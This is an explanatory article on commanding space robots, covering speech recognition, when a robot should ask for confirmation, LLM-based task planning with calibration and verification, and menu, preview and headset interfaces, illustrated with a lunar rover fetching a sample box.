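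Neither IBM nor ActuIA mentions a read-back, a minimum confidence score or a list of permitted commands, and neither reports how many instructions the system misunderstood. The engineers may have built in checks that these announcements of a success left out. The demonstration shows that a spoken command could cross between two agencies' robots and networks.

The server on the ground is another limitation. Sending speech to Earth for processing adds little delay from low orbit but far too much from Mars, so speech software for distant missions has to run on site. Salazar points out that electronics that can withstand deep-space radiation are roughly ten times slower than ordinary parts, which limits the size of the model a crew can bring.

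CNES, the French space agency, is developing an assistant that works without a connection to Earth. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) describes how it handles requests to a habitat or a prototype rover. A small, fast program compares the transcript of each request with a set of known requests. If the program's confidence is above an adjustable threshold, the assistant acts directly, typically within 200 milliseconds. Doubtful or complicated requests go to a large language model, which can reason about them and choose a tool, such as the rover's arm.

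The threshold in this design applies to how well the text fits a known request. If the speech software transcribes an astronaut's "turn left" as "turn right", the text fits perfectly and the rover turns the wrong way. To catch that error, the system would also have to consider how uncertain the transcription is.

### The robot of Google and NASA

NASA and Google are working on a robot that could help a crew with cargo and medical care. *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions* (Dille, 2026) describes it as a proof of concept. Its main work would be moving equipment, organising tools and handling supplies (*NASA and Google test AI-powered robot for space missions*, ICT&health, 2026). If an astronaut had severe back pain that might come from kidney stones, the robot could fetch and prepare the ultrasound equipment. The crew's medical officer would interpret the images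 and decide on treatment.

Voice control is still a plan, as the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал reports in *NASA привлекает Google к разработке нового робота* (2026). The developers want astronauts to be able to ask for a measurement of vital signs or a simple ultrasound scan, with the medical officer supervising. They have tested about 15 compact computers to find one that can run the system without help from Earth.

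The headline of *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the robot a success rate of 85 per cent and presents this as a sign of early-stage development, but does not say what the robot succeeded at. If the robot does not yet take voice commands, the figure probably describes physical tasks rather than speech recognition. It should not be compared with the Shuttle figures of 90 and 97 per cent, which count recognised words.

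If 85 per cent is the share of physical tasks completed, adding a speech recogniser that was right 97 per cent of the time would lower the combined success rate to about 82 per cent, assuming the two kinds of failure were independent. The crew would see a robot drop the ultrasound probe, but a misheard command could be harder to notice because the robot might carry out the wrong task perfectly.

### When the robot should ask

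Questions annoy people and wrong actions can do damage, so designers need a rule for when the robot should ask. Let p be the probability that it has recognised the command correctly. If it acts at once, the expected cost is the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of a wrong action:

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong action

If it asks first, it pays the cost of asking. Assume for now that the answer always clears up the error. Acting at once is then the better choice only if

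(1 − p) × cost of a wrong action < cost of asking

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a wrong action)

If a question costs 1 unit and a wrong action costs 1,000, the threshold is 1 − 1/1,000, or 0.999. The rover should ask unless it is more than 99.9 per cent sure. Other commands need other thresholds, as these invented costs illustrate:

| Command | Cost of asking | Cost of a wrong action | Act without asking if p is above |
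|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the lander | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Take the sample box to the lander | 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Stop | 50 | 5 | Any value |

For "stop", asking for confirmation is worse than stopping needlessly, because it wastes time when somebody may be in danger. The formula gives a threshold of −9, which every probability exceeds, so the rover should stop even if there is only a small chance that it heard the word.

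The rule depends on p being accurate, meaning that of the commands the recogniser rates at 0.999, 999 in 1,000 must be correct. Many confidence scores do not meet this condition. In the DLR test, DeepSpeech's scores averaged almost −17 for correct transcripts and about −15 for wrong ones. A higher number means more confidence, so wrong transcripts were rated slightly higher on average, and a threshold on that score would have been useless for rejecting them.

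Checking a claim of 99.9 per cent accuracy also takes many test commands. An engineer who wants to be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 commands without a mistake, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The DLR test had 1,089 usable recordings, counting every kind of phrase.

A recogniser with the 97 per cent accuracy of the retrained Shuttle system, but no way to separate its good results from its bad ones, would have to ask about every command. Over 200 commands, the astronaut would answer 200 questions so that the rover could avoid about six errors. If each error counts as 1,000 units, asking every time is still justified in theory, but the astronaut may lose patience and stop using the system. Salazar warns that crews go back to familiar controls if the alternative is not accurate or usable enough, so each added question does more harm than the one before.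 A recogniser that can flag its doubtful results is therefore more useful than its average accuracy suggests.

The derivation also assumed that asking always works. If a question reveals only a fraction r of the errors, the threshold becomes

p > 1 − (cost of asking ÷ (r × cost of a wrong action))

When r is one half, the threshold for the sample box falls from 0.999 to 0.998. The rover asks slightly less often because each question is less useful. More wrong commands then get past this check, so the mission needs another way to catch them.

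### What a read-back catches

Suppose the rover misrecognizes a word as "bag" and the astronaut's wrist display shows "Take the sample bag to the lander and keep clear of the power cable." The astronaut sees the wrong word and rejects the command. The read-back would work just as well if the astronaut had said "bag" by mistake and the rover had recognized it correctly.

A display can reveal errors that are inaudible in a spoken read-back. If the software transcribes "write" as "right", the read-back will still sound correct. A display shows the error, but the astronaut has to look away from the work to see it.

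People also miss errors in the read-back. With the 90 per cent accuracy of STS-78, a recogniser would get about 20 of 200 commands wrong, and an astronaut who noticed 19 of those errors would still let one through. Attention is likely to fade after a long run of correct read-backs, when saying "yes" has become a habit. The software could also mishear "no", so a button on the suit would be safer for confirming a risky command.

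A misunderstood meaning is harder to catch. Suppose the astronaut wants the rover to stay two metres from the power cable, because a loose loop could catch a wheel, but the rover's software treats half a metre as clear. The rover reads back "keep clear of the power cable", and the astronaut confirms the command because the wording is correct. The readback doesn't reveal the disagreement because it doesn't include a distance.

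The rover can reveal more of its interpretation by reading back the command it plans to execute, such as "Carry box 3 to the lander, staying at least 0.5 metres from the cable." The astronaut can then object to the distance. The software must fill in what the instruction left unsaid before it can produce this sentence. Even then, the astronaut will notice that box 3 is the empty one only if they know the boxes by number.

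## Turning an instruction into a plan

The rover needs software that can interpret ordinary sentences and fill in what the astronaut left unsaid. Engineers increasingly use a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model receives the astronaut's sentence, a description of the scene, a list of the robot's actions and the required format of the answer. It then writes a plan one short piece of text at a time, favouring pieces likely to follow what came before. Other software converts the finished text into commands.

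A likely sentence may still be wrong for this rover. For the errand with the sample box, a model might write:

1. Drive to box 3.
2. Scan the seal of box 3.
3. Pick up box 3.
4. Drive to the lander, staying 0.5 metres from the power cable.
5. Put down the box and return to the astronaut by the shortest route.

The plan reads well, but it names box 3 when the samples are in box 1, and it relies on a seal scanner that the rover does not have. It also adds a figure of 0.5 metres that the astronaut never mentioned and omits the condition about the cable from the return drive. Simple software can find the missing scanner by comparing each step with the list of actions, but it cannot tell that the box is wrong.

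Fluent plans often fail even when the task is fully specified. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave language models 200 planning problems with safety conditions, such as tightening one nut before another. A checker looked first for format errors (unreadable text or undefined actions), then for unmet preconditions, broken safety conditions and missed goals, in that order. GPT-5.6 Sol made no format errors, yet 73 per cent of its plans contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, and only 26.5 per cent succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 31 per cent. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate reasoning, which probably lowered both success rates.

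These results suggest using the language model to interpret the instruction and other software to work out the plan.

### Recording what the operator left open

Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026), in *OrbitTAMP*, divide the work in this way for a spacecraft that inspects another spacecraft in low Earth orbit. Their language model produces a partial specification, a structured record of what the operator said, with everything left unsaid marked as open. The record has six fields:

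- the operator's priorities among fuel, flight time, observation and safety margin
- hard constraints, such as a fuel limit or the size of the zone around the target that the spacecraft must not enter
- the sequence of behaviours, such as approaching from behind or holding position
- the duration of each behaviour
- the total flight time
- the waypoint at the end of each behaviour

The symbol ⊥ marks an open entry. A duration can be open, an exact number or a range, so the model can record "within five orbits" without inventing an exact time. A waypoint can be open, a named region or a position with only some of its coordinates filled in. The model's instructions are to record only what the command supports, though priorities and constraints that the operator doesn't mention receive default values. Later stages can fill open entries but cannot change the others. This protects what the operator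 asked for, but it also means that later stages can't correct an entry if the model misread the command.

The next stage uses a graph of five regions around the target and 13 types of permitted behaviour, each of which holds the spacecraft in one region or moves it to another. For operational reasons, some regions are not directly connected. The graph allows 466 routes of two or three behaviours. With five possible durations for each behaviour, that makes 49,350 plans, few enough for software to list and compare.

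In one worked example, the spacecraft starts about 156 metres behind the target. The operator asks it to drift to the target, stay near it for one orbit and withdraw to a region ahead of it, all within five orbits, and cares more about fuel than about observation. The system handles this in four stages:

1. The language model records the three behaviours, the one-orbit stay, the five-orbit limit and the priorities. It leaves the other two durations and the first waypoint open.
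2. Planning software lists every plan that fits both the record and the graph. A smaller learned model estimates the fuel use and other qualities of each plan, and the chance that a workable trajectory exists. The software discards plans with a chance below 50 per cent and ranks the rest by the operator's priorities. It chooses durations of 2.5, 1 and 1.5 orbits.
3. Another module proposes a position in each region, with the last one 175 metres ahead of the target.
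4. An optimiser calculates the engine firings that use the least fuel while obeying the orbital dynamics and keeping the spacecraft at least 30 metres from the target. It can move the waypoints within their regions, and it moves the last one to 100 metres ahead.

The optimiser also requires that, if the spacecraft lost control at any step along the path, it would drift for a full orbit without entering the forbidden zone. The system accepts a plan only if the optimiser finds a trajectory that meets all these conditions.

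### How well OrbitTAMP recovered the operator's meaning

Takubo and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 300 commands. They created each specification first and then used templates to turn it into English, so they knew the exact right answer for each command. They used 100 commands to develop the prompt. Another 100 described new missions in the same styles of English, and the last 100 described new missions in the clipped style of radio traffic. An answer counted as exact only if the whole specification was right.

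| Software that interpreted the command | Development commands, % exact | New missions, familiar style, % exact | New missions, radio style, % exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75 | 78 | 70 |
| Ministral3-8B | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| Hand-written rules | 92 | 92 | 57 |

GPT-5.6 Terra was the only frontier model in the test, and its score did not drop with the unfamiliar style. But every command used only mission types and manoeuvres that the system supports. Real operators change their minds mid-sentence and ask for things nobody planned for, so the system would probably score below 98 per cent with them.

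The same model did much worse without the form and the graph, when it had to propose durations and positions directly from the command. It rarely produced a trajectory that matched the operator's intention. Part of this gap comes from the test conditions, because the model reached its limit of 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on 158 of the 300 commands and returned nothing. But OrbitTAMP worked with a limit of 900 tokens per call.

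In another comparison, the model received the form and the graph but had to fill in the whole plan in one step. Its plans often matched the operator's intention, but OrbitTAMP more often found the trajectory that best suited the operator's priorities. The form and the graph therefore seem to account for most of the improvement in understanding instructions, and the step-by-step search mainly improves the choice among acceptable plans.

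Smaller models matter in space because they need less computing power. Qwen3.5-9B has about 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, and ran in about 10 gigabytes of memory. Takubo and colleagues added a verifier that checks each draft for missing fields, unknown terms, inconsistent times and a few patterns of movement that it can recognise in the command, then returns any errors to the model for correction. With up to two revisions, the share of exact answers rose from 75 to 88 per cent, and further revisions brought no improvement. They measured this only on the development commands, so the gain on new ones is unknown.

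Most of the remaining errors were well-formed specifications with the wrong meaning. A similar verifier for the rover would reject "box 7" if there were only three boxes, but it would accept the empty box 3.

The hand-written rules produced a completed trajectory for 85 per cent of the radio-style commands but satisfied the intended specification for only 60 per cent. For about a quarter of the commands, the spacecraft would therefore have flown a path that passed every physical check but did something the operator had not asked for.

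### A partial specification for the rover

The same kind of record for the astronaut's command might look like this:

| Item | What the astronaut said | Entry in the record | Who could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "Take … to" | Carry one object | No gap |
| Object | "the sample box" | A sample box; which one is open | The astronaut, if there are several |
| Destination | "the lander" | The lander; the exact spot is open | The planner, from approved spots |
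| Cable | "keep clear of the power cable" | Applies throughout; the distance is open | A flight rule or the astronaut |
| Crossing the cable if it blocks the way | Nothing | Open | The astronaut |
| Route and speed | Nothing | Open | The planner |
| Deadline | Nothing | Open | A mission default |
| After delivery | Nothing | Open | A mission default, such as "stop and wait" |

The astronaut stated the condition for the cable but not the distance, so the record has to keep the condition and mark only the distance as open. If the model left the whole entry open, a later stage could fill it with a default that ignores the cable.

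OrbitTAMP uses software or default values to fill its open entries, without asking the operator. That works for the rover's route, since the astronaut probably doesn't care which side of a rock it passes. It works badly for choosing the box, because no calculation can reveal which one the astronaut meant. The rover therefore needs a way to decide which open entries to ask about.

### Deciding when to ask

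*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses a multiple-choice question to estimate a language model's confidence in each possible next step. The model proposes four steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. KnowNo uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which makes it a poor measure of confidence.

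The model may be overconfident, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares the model's confidence with known answers:

1. Engineers collect n example situations and label the correct next step in each.
2. For each example, they calculate a calibration score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct step. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little credit.
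3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If there are several, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the rover's engineers have 99 examples and accept an error rate of 0.1. The rank is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so they take the 90th of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.78, the rover keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.22:

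| Next step | Model's confidence | Does the rover keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up box 3 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Pick up box 1 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Pick up the sample bag | 0.11 | No |
| Wait | 0.04 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the rover asks, "Box 1 or box 3?" Without calibration, it would have chosen the option the model ranked highest and delivered the empty box.

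The method works because of a symmetry between the new situation and the examples. Calculating the calibration score for the new situation as well would make 100 scores. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 ranks. The rover keeps the correct option whenever the new score is no higher than q, which happens when that score is among the lowest 90, so the chance of keeping the correct option is at least 90 in 100. This holds even if the model is poor, since a worse model only leaves more options on the list.

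Ren and colleagues tested this in 50 trials in which a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The arm completed 74 per cent of its tasks, against a target of 75 per cent. Without help, it completed 38 per cent. They used Google's PaLM 2, a language model that is now several generations old, and a current model would probably need less help.

### What the guarantee covers

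KnowNo guarantees that the options the robot keeps will include the correct one in, on average, at least a fraction 1 − ε of new situations. For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest confidence given to the correct option at any step, so that the guarantee applies to the whole task.

The average is also taken over the different sets of examples that could have been collected. With 99 examples and a target error rate of 0.1, a single set could give a true success rate from about 83 to 95 per cent. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter setting, which gave them 99 per cent confidence that their set would meet the target.

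Lower error rates require more examples. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula requires at least 999, because with fewer the rank would be higher than the number of scores. Labelling that many is manageable, since 400 single-step examples took about an hour and a half, but finding 999 realistic situations on the Moon would be much harder.

A rover can also meet the 90 per cent target while getting every unusual command wrong. For example, if 95 of every 100 commands are routine and the rover handles them all correctly, it could fail the other five and still exceed the target. Delivering an empty box and hitting the power cable each count as one error under the guarantee. Calibrating separately for different types of action would help. *CompCPZ* (2026) does this for families of robot movements, but it needs a set of examples for each family.

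The new situations must also resemble the examples. A rover calibrated in a test yard on Earth will meet different light and terrain at the lunar south pole, and its operators may phrase commands differently when they are tired. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee may not hold after such a change, and describes a version that tolerates change up to a chosen size. Choosing that size still requires someone to estimate how different the Moon will be.

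KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly, as *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) drops this assumption and tests robots with a simulated person who is right 80 per cent of the time. An astronaut should be right more often, but if the rover asked such a person for help with 60 per cent of its tasks, wrong answers could lower a guaranteed success rate of 90 per cent to 78 per cent.

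Two other assumptions are that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. If the rover's camera misses box 1, the model's options will not include it.

The guarantee also does not limit the number of questions. In the food-sorting trials, the arm asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of the tasks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) traces much of this problem to overconfident models, because calibration compensates for overconfidence by keeping too many options. It therefore has the model consider what the person might have meant before rating the options. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the model to leave fewer options, which also reduced the number of requests for help.

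### Checking what the model produces

Some systems check the command before a model writes any plan. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that the result of the task might create. The model considers the task alone, then the surroundings, and then the person the robot is serving. It also lists missing facts and marks the critical ones. Fixed rules then determine whether the system authorises the command, rejects it or asks the operator a question.

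The system always asks a question when a critical fact is missing, so it would ask about the cable if the model marked the distance as critical. On 230 test commands, it accepted fewer defective commands than the systems it was compared with, and still accepted most harmless ones. However, the fixed rules depend on the model's list, so they cannot act on a hazard missing from it.

Other software checks the plan while the model is still working on it. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes find a correct plan and then abandon it. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) pauses the model at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", extracts the plan so far and runs it through a formal checker. If the plan is valid, the software stops the model and keeps the plan; if it breaks a rule, the software reports the failed step to the model.

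On 500 standard planning problems, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 82.8 to 93.2 per cent. Letting the model also revise rejected answers raised it to 98.4 per cent. A classical planner, which searches systematically through preconditions and effects, solved all 500.

That result supports leaving planning to a classical planner when engineers can describe the task in a form it can use. But the search can become very slow. In the *SLoSa* tests, Xu and colleagues gave two classical planners stacking problems with 10 to 50 blocks, and many of the larger problems were still unsolved after five minutes.

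They also ran verified plans on a small robot arm. In 30 trials with their best-trained model, the checker accepted 19 plans and the arm completed 14 of them. It failed on the other five because it placed blocks too inaccurately or could not reach the top of the stack. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a plan can also pass verification while relying on outdated observations or an incomplete description of the world. The next checks on the rover's plan, against formal rules and in simulation, have the same limitation.

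The test for success can also be wrong, so a robot could follow the instruction and still fail the test. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed robot tasks. In about a quarter of them, the success test either required something the instruction had not mentioned or contradicted the instruction.

### Fixed command lists or open language

Mission designers could avoid many of these problems by accepting only a fixed list of commands, as the Shuttle's voice system did. Engineers can test each command in advance, and the software cannot generate new ones. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that robots inside space stations still mostly follow set procedures with known objects and offer little support for open-ended instructions. In the OrbitTAMP tests, hand-written rules also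 outperformed both small language models on familiar phrasing, and engineers can read such rules line by line.

But the rules got only 57 per cent of the radio-style commands right, and astronauts talk to each other by radio. Engineers could add rules for that style, but they would have to add more for every new way of speaking. A fixed list also makes the crew remember the right words while they are busy, and cannot cover a task that nobody expected.

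Designers can let people phrase requests freely while limiting the robot to skills it has already learned. Li and colleagues describe SayCan, an earlier system in which a language model rates how well each of the robot's skills suits the request. The software multiplies this rating by the estimated chance that the skill will work in the present situation, and the robot performs the skill with the highest result.

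A system called Code as Policies has the model write a program that combines the robot's basic functions. Such a program can handle a wider range of tasks. Engineers can inspect and store it, but they cannot test every combination of functions in advance.

For the rover, the best choice seems to be open language with a fixed set of actions, plus a few fixed words, such as "stop", that bypass the language model. The fixed set of actions removes the seal scanner from the example plan but not the wrong box. Wang and colleagues also note that a restricted set of choices limits what the model can command, while the software that carries out the choice determines what the robot physically does. "Drive to the lander" could be on the approved list and still take the rover over the cable.

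More flexible planning is easiest to justify when something breaks and no crew is there to fix it. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, simulated faults at an unoccupied lunar base. In one, a power unit fails, the spare part in the inventory turns out to be unusable, and the only good parts are in a unit that is still switched on. In 21 test runs with unforeseen faults, a rover using their planning method completed 20, while two systems based on prewritten procedures completed none.

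Huang and colleagues assume that the language model's plan may be wrong and that nobody may be available to answer questions, because the Earth regularly drops below the horizon at the lunar poles. Their software lets the rover act on the model's assumptions when the action is reversible, since a mistake then only causes a delay. Before an irreversible action, the rover must confirm every precondition with a measurement or, where the rules require it, with permission from Earth.

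In 21,000 randomised simulations with accurate measurements, this method never carried out a hazardous action, while a method that always acted on its assumptions carried one out in 7 per cent of them. The cautious method's typical run took only 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a method that confirmed the preconditions of every action.

One of the two irreversible actions in these simulations is handing over cargo, which locks into place at its destination. If the lander has such a lock, the rover could pick up box 3 and drive it to the lander without checking its assumptions, but it would have to confirm the preconditions before handing the box over. This check would prevent the rover from delivering the wrong box only if somebody had listed "the box contains the samples" as a precondition.

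## Specifying a task on a screen

An operator who chooses tasks from a menu can't ask for a tool the robot lacks, and can point at a box instead of describing it. But a capable robot has too many possible commands for an ordinary menu. Leidner, Birkenkampf and Lii note in *Context-Aware Mission Control for Astronaut-Robot Collaboration* that an astronaut could not remember them all as voice commands, and that a small screen would need nested menus to hold them. They designed a menu that changes with the robot's surroundings and offers only the commands that make sense at that moment.

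In METERON SUPVIS Justin, an experiment by DLR and ESA, astronauts on the International Space Station used a tablet to command Rollin' Justin, a wheeled humanoid robot, as it looked after a mock Martian solar farm in Germany.

### How the software builds the menu

Rollin' Justin's software organises its knowledge by object. The entry for a solar panel contains the panel's shape and the actions the robot can perform on it, with their preconditions and effects. When the robot recognises a panel, the software combines those actions with the other objects in the scene to produce a list of possible commands.

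The list soon becomes long. Suppose the lunar rover recognizes six objects: three boxes, the sample bag, the lander and the power cable. The general action "carry A to B" produces 6 × 5 = 30 commands, including "carry the lander to box 2". Bauer and colleagues explain that Rollin' Justin had the same problem because its "pick" action applied by default to every object, however large or heavy.

The software shortens the list in four steps:

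1. It keeps only the actions that mission control has approved for the mission. At the solar farm, the robot could work the power switch only with its left hand and plug in its data probe only with its right, so the astronaut never had to choose a hand.
2. It calculates how many actions each command would take and removes those that take none or too many.
3. It removes commands for objects more than 1.5 metres from the robot. The astronaut has to drive the robot closer first.
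4. It applies rules for particular situations. For example, the robot could not drive while its probe was plugged into a panel.

The second step uses preconditions and effects, which can also support a formal check of a whole plan. If γ is the number of actions needed, the rule was:

| γ | Situation | On the menu? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The result already holds | No |
| 1 | The robot can start at once | Yes |
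| 2 | One other action has to come first | Yes |
| 3 or more | Several actions have to come first | No |

Long sequences are more likely to fail when nobody intervenes, which is why mission control might hide them.

For the rover, mission control might approve only carrying the boxes and the bag to the lander, which cuts the 30 commands to four. If box 2 is already at the lander, its command disappears because γ is 0. If the bag is 20 metres away, the distance limit removes that command too, leaving only the commands for box 1 and box 3. Picking up a box, driving to the lander and putting the box down are three actions, so a limit of two actions would hide the whole task. Mission control would have to raise the limit, or the astronaut would have to command the task in parts.

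Leidner and colleagues restricted the menu because some novices in early trials were too cautious with the robot, while others overestimated it and caused several critical situations.

The robot applies the filters itself, so the menu can change after every action without waiting for Earth. Mission control takes longer to withdraw a command. Suppose a signal takes 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and a hazard appears beside the robot. Mission control learns of the hazard after 20 minutes, and its order to remove the command arrives 20 minutes later. The dangerous command stays on the menu for those 40 minutes unless a filter already on the robot removes it.

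### Commanding Rollin' Justin from a tablet

Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues describe the tablet's display in *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*. The display showed live video from the camera in the robot's head, with an outline drawn over each object the robot recognised. If an outline did not line up with the real object, the astronaut could see that the robot had its position wrong and needed recalibrating.

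Giving a command took up to five steps:

1. The astronaut tapped an outlined object, and its commands appeared on the right of the screen. With no object selected, the list held commands for the robot itself, such as driving or pointing the camera.
2. The astronaut chose a command. A button with rounded ends sent it immediately, while a rectangular button opened a window with settings.
3. In that window, the astronaut set the parameters. To drive the robot, they picked a position and direction on a map seen from above. To turn a solar panel, they set its new angle. The software offered only values that suited the situation, such as destinations on the map.
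4. The robot planned the movement and carried it out. If one way of grasping an object didn't work, the planner looked for another.
5. The astronaut watched the video and corrected any mistake with a further command.

The experiment had three sessions of four hours each, with harder tasks each time:

| Session | Astronauts | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Paolo Nespoli, Jack Fischer and Randy Bresnik | Survey the site, inspect the equipment, read data and operate switches |
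| March 2018 | Scott Tingle | Turn and clean solar panels |
| Later in 2018 | Alexander Gerst | Fetch a component and install it |

*The Robot as an Avatar or Co-worker?* (Lii, Riecke and colleagues, 2018) reports that the five astronauts completed every run of the six task scenarios. The astronauts found the system easy to use and not mentally demanding. Those who had trained on the ground were faster, but one crew member who knew nothing about the system joined in spontaneously, learned from a colleague on the spot and finished the task quickly.

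Astronauts normally follow written procedures for every step of an experiment. Here they worked without them, and they used the menu to get through some situations they had not trained for. But mission control knew the tasks and had trimmed the menu to fit those tasks, and the robot already had models of all the objects. The results are good evidence that a menu can guide someone through a job its designers expected. They are much weaker evidence about how many errors the menu prevents, because there were no failures and no other interface for comparison.

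Some astronauts found the short command names ambiguous and wanted optional explanations. All four from the first two sessions asked for more ways to command the robot. They wanted single commands for whole jobs and basic ones, such as "open hand", for problems the robot could not solve by itself.

### Surface Avatar and the choice of control

DLR and ESA's next series of experiments, Surface Avatar, began in 2022 and let astronauts either do a task themselves or delegate it. They could also delegate a task to one robot while operating another themselves. DLR's *Surface Avatar* calls this scalable autonomy. The control station had a screen with a menu, a joystick for driving and a force-feedback device for moving the robot's arm. In the first sessions, two astronauts commanded only one robot, Rollin' Justin, according to *Extending the Knowledge Driven Approach for Scalable Autonomy Teleoperation*.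 The sessions in 2023 and 2024 each used three robots.

The last session took place on 24 July 2025, with four robots and one NASA astronaut, Jonny Kim. According to DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025), Kim had Spot, a four-legged ESA robot with a gripper, find the sample containers and Rollin' Justin take them to a lander. Both robots worked autonomously, so he could turn to other tasks. He also directly controlled ESA's Interact rover to pick up a container.

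The next task was to explore a cave. Interact carried Bert, a small four-legged DLR robot, to the entrance. The team on the ground had deliberately jammed one of Bert's legs, and no menu command could free it. But Bert's software could learn new ways of walking by trial and error. Kim had Bert try different gaits and rated them until it found one that worked on three legs. He then steered Bert through the cave with the joystick, watching through Bert's camera.

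The fault surprised Kim, but the team had chosen it and equipped Bert to learn. The test is therefore better evidence that an astronaut can use such a tool than that the system can cope with unforeseen faults. DLR reports that Kim finished all the tasks, including the optional ones, within two and a half hours, but gives no figures for mistaken commands or failed attempts.

Kim also had Neal AI, a chatbot built on a large language model from the French company Mistral AI. DLR trained it for Surface Avatar, and it answered Kim's questions about the robots, the control station and the screen while he prepared for the session. It did not command the robots. An assistant like this could give the explanations that the earlier astronauts wanted, and on Mars it could answer sooner than Earth could. But if it explained a button wrongly, the astronaut might press that button with confidence, and DLR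 does not report how often Neal AI's answers were correct.

### Previewing the robot's movement

On the SUPVIS Justin tablet, the astronaut chose a task and then watched the robot perform it. PickNik Robotics, a company in Colorado, has developed software with NASA funding that adds a step in between. In Moll's *A General Framework for Remote Command and Control of Robots in Space*, opening a door works like this:

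1. The operator clicks three points in a camera image, one on the axis of the door handle and two along the hinges.
2. The software uses a depth camera to find the door's surface and turn these clicks into positions in three dimensions.
3. A template for doors supplies the constraints. The handle turns about one axis, and the door swings about another.
4. A planner calculates how the arm can grasp the handle and open the door without hitting anything it knows about.
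5. The screen shows the planned movement, and the operator approves or cancels it.
6. If the operator approves, the robot carries it out.

If the operator marked the hinges on the wrong side of the door, the preview would show the arm pulling in an impossible direction. An operator who noticed the mistake could cancel before anything broke.

However, the preview uses the planner's model of the surroundings, so an error in the model can also appear in the preview. If the camera missed a cable hanging in front of the door, the preview would show the arm moving through empty space. One of the planning tools also assumes that only the robot changes its surroundings. If a crew member left a bag in front of the door after the operator approved the plan, the movement would no longer be safe.

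The request for approval is one building block of a task, and operators can combine the blocks as they like, so a mission would need a rule against building risky tasks without it. Moll reports that the software runs on five types of robot arm but gives no results from trials with operators, so its effect on errors is unknown.

### Commanding a robot while working outside

An astronaut outside a spacecraft may have both hands full and be unable to use a tablet. CISRU, a project by the company GMV with ESA funding, addresses this with a mixed-reality headset, which overlays information on the wearer's view. The paper *CISRU* (Romero-Azpitarte, Guerra and colleagues, 2023) describes a device based on Microsoft's HoloLens 2 that lets the astronaut command rovers by gaze and voice, or with gestures. The astronaut can also communicate through a screen on the suit's forearm.

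The rovers work under supervised autonomy, and requests can also go from a rover to the astronaut. In one scenario, a rover inspected solar panels, found damage and told the astronaut which panel needed repair. If it detected that the astronaut had fallen, it asked them to confirm the accident, and it contacted the control centre if they answered "HELP" or did not answer. Treating silence as a call for help makes sense after a fall, but a rover waiting for permission to move should not move if it gets no answer.

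GMV tested the system in the summer of 2023 with two rovers on simulated planetary terrain. Romero-Azpitarte and colleagues do not report how often the headset selected the right object or how long commands took. The headset could select the wrong object when objects are close together. An error of 2 degrees in its estimate of where the astronaut is looking shifts the selected point by about 17 centimetres at a distance of 5 metres, which could be enough to select box 3 instead of box 1.

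### Errors that remain

A wrong selection can produce a valid command. If boxes 1 and 3 stand side by side and the astronaut taps the wrong outline, the rover will plan a good route for the empty box. On a tablet like the one for SUPVIS Justin, a mistaken tap on a button with rounded ends would start the robot at once.

The software can also mix up objects. CISRU's tracking software gives each object a number and follows it from one image to the next, but it could reassign the number if a very similar object appeared. Romero-Azpitarte and colleagues thought this unlikely because there would be so few astronauts and robots. Identical sample boxes would make it more likely, and the astronaut could then choose the right label and still get the wrong box. Rollin' Justin recognises objects by printed markers, which would help it tell the boxes apart, but the markers don't show whether a box is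 empty.

Errors can also come from an outdated model of the scene. Rollin' Justin's menu updates after each of the robot's own actions. If a colleague moved the power cable while a rover with similar software stood still, the video would show the cable in its new place, but the rover's model might keep the old position. The astronaut could notice the cable's outline over bare ground, but the error would be easier to spot if the screen showed when the rover last detected each object.

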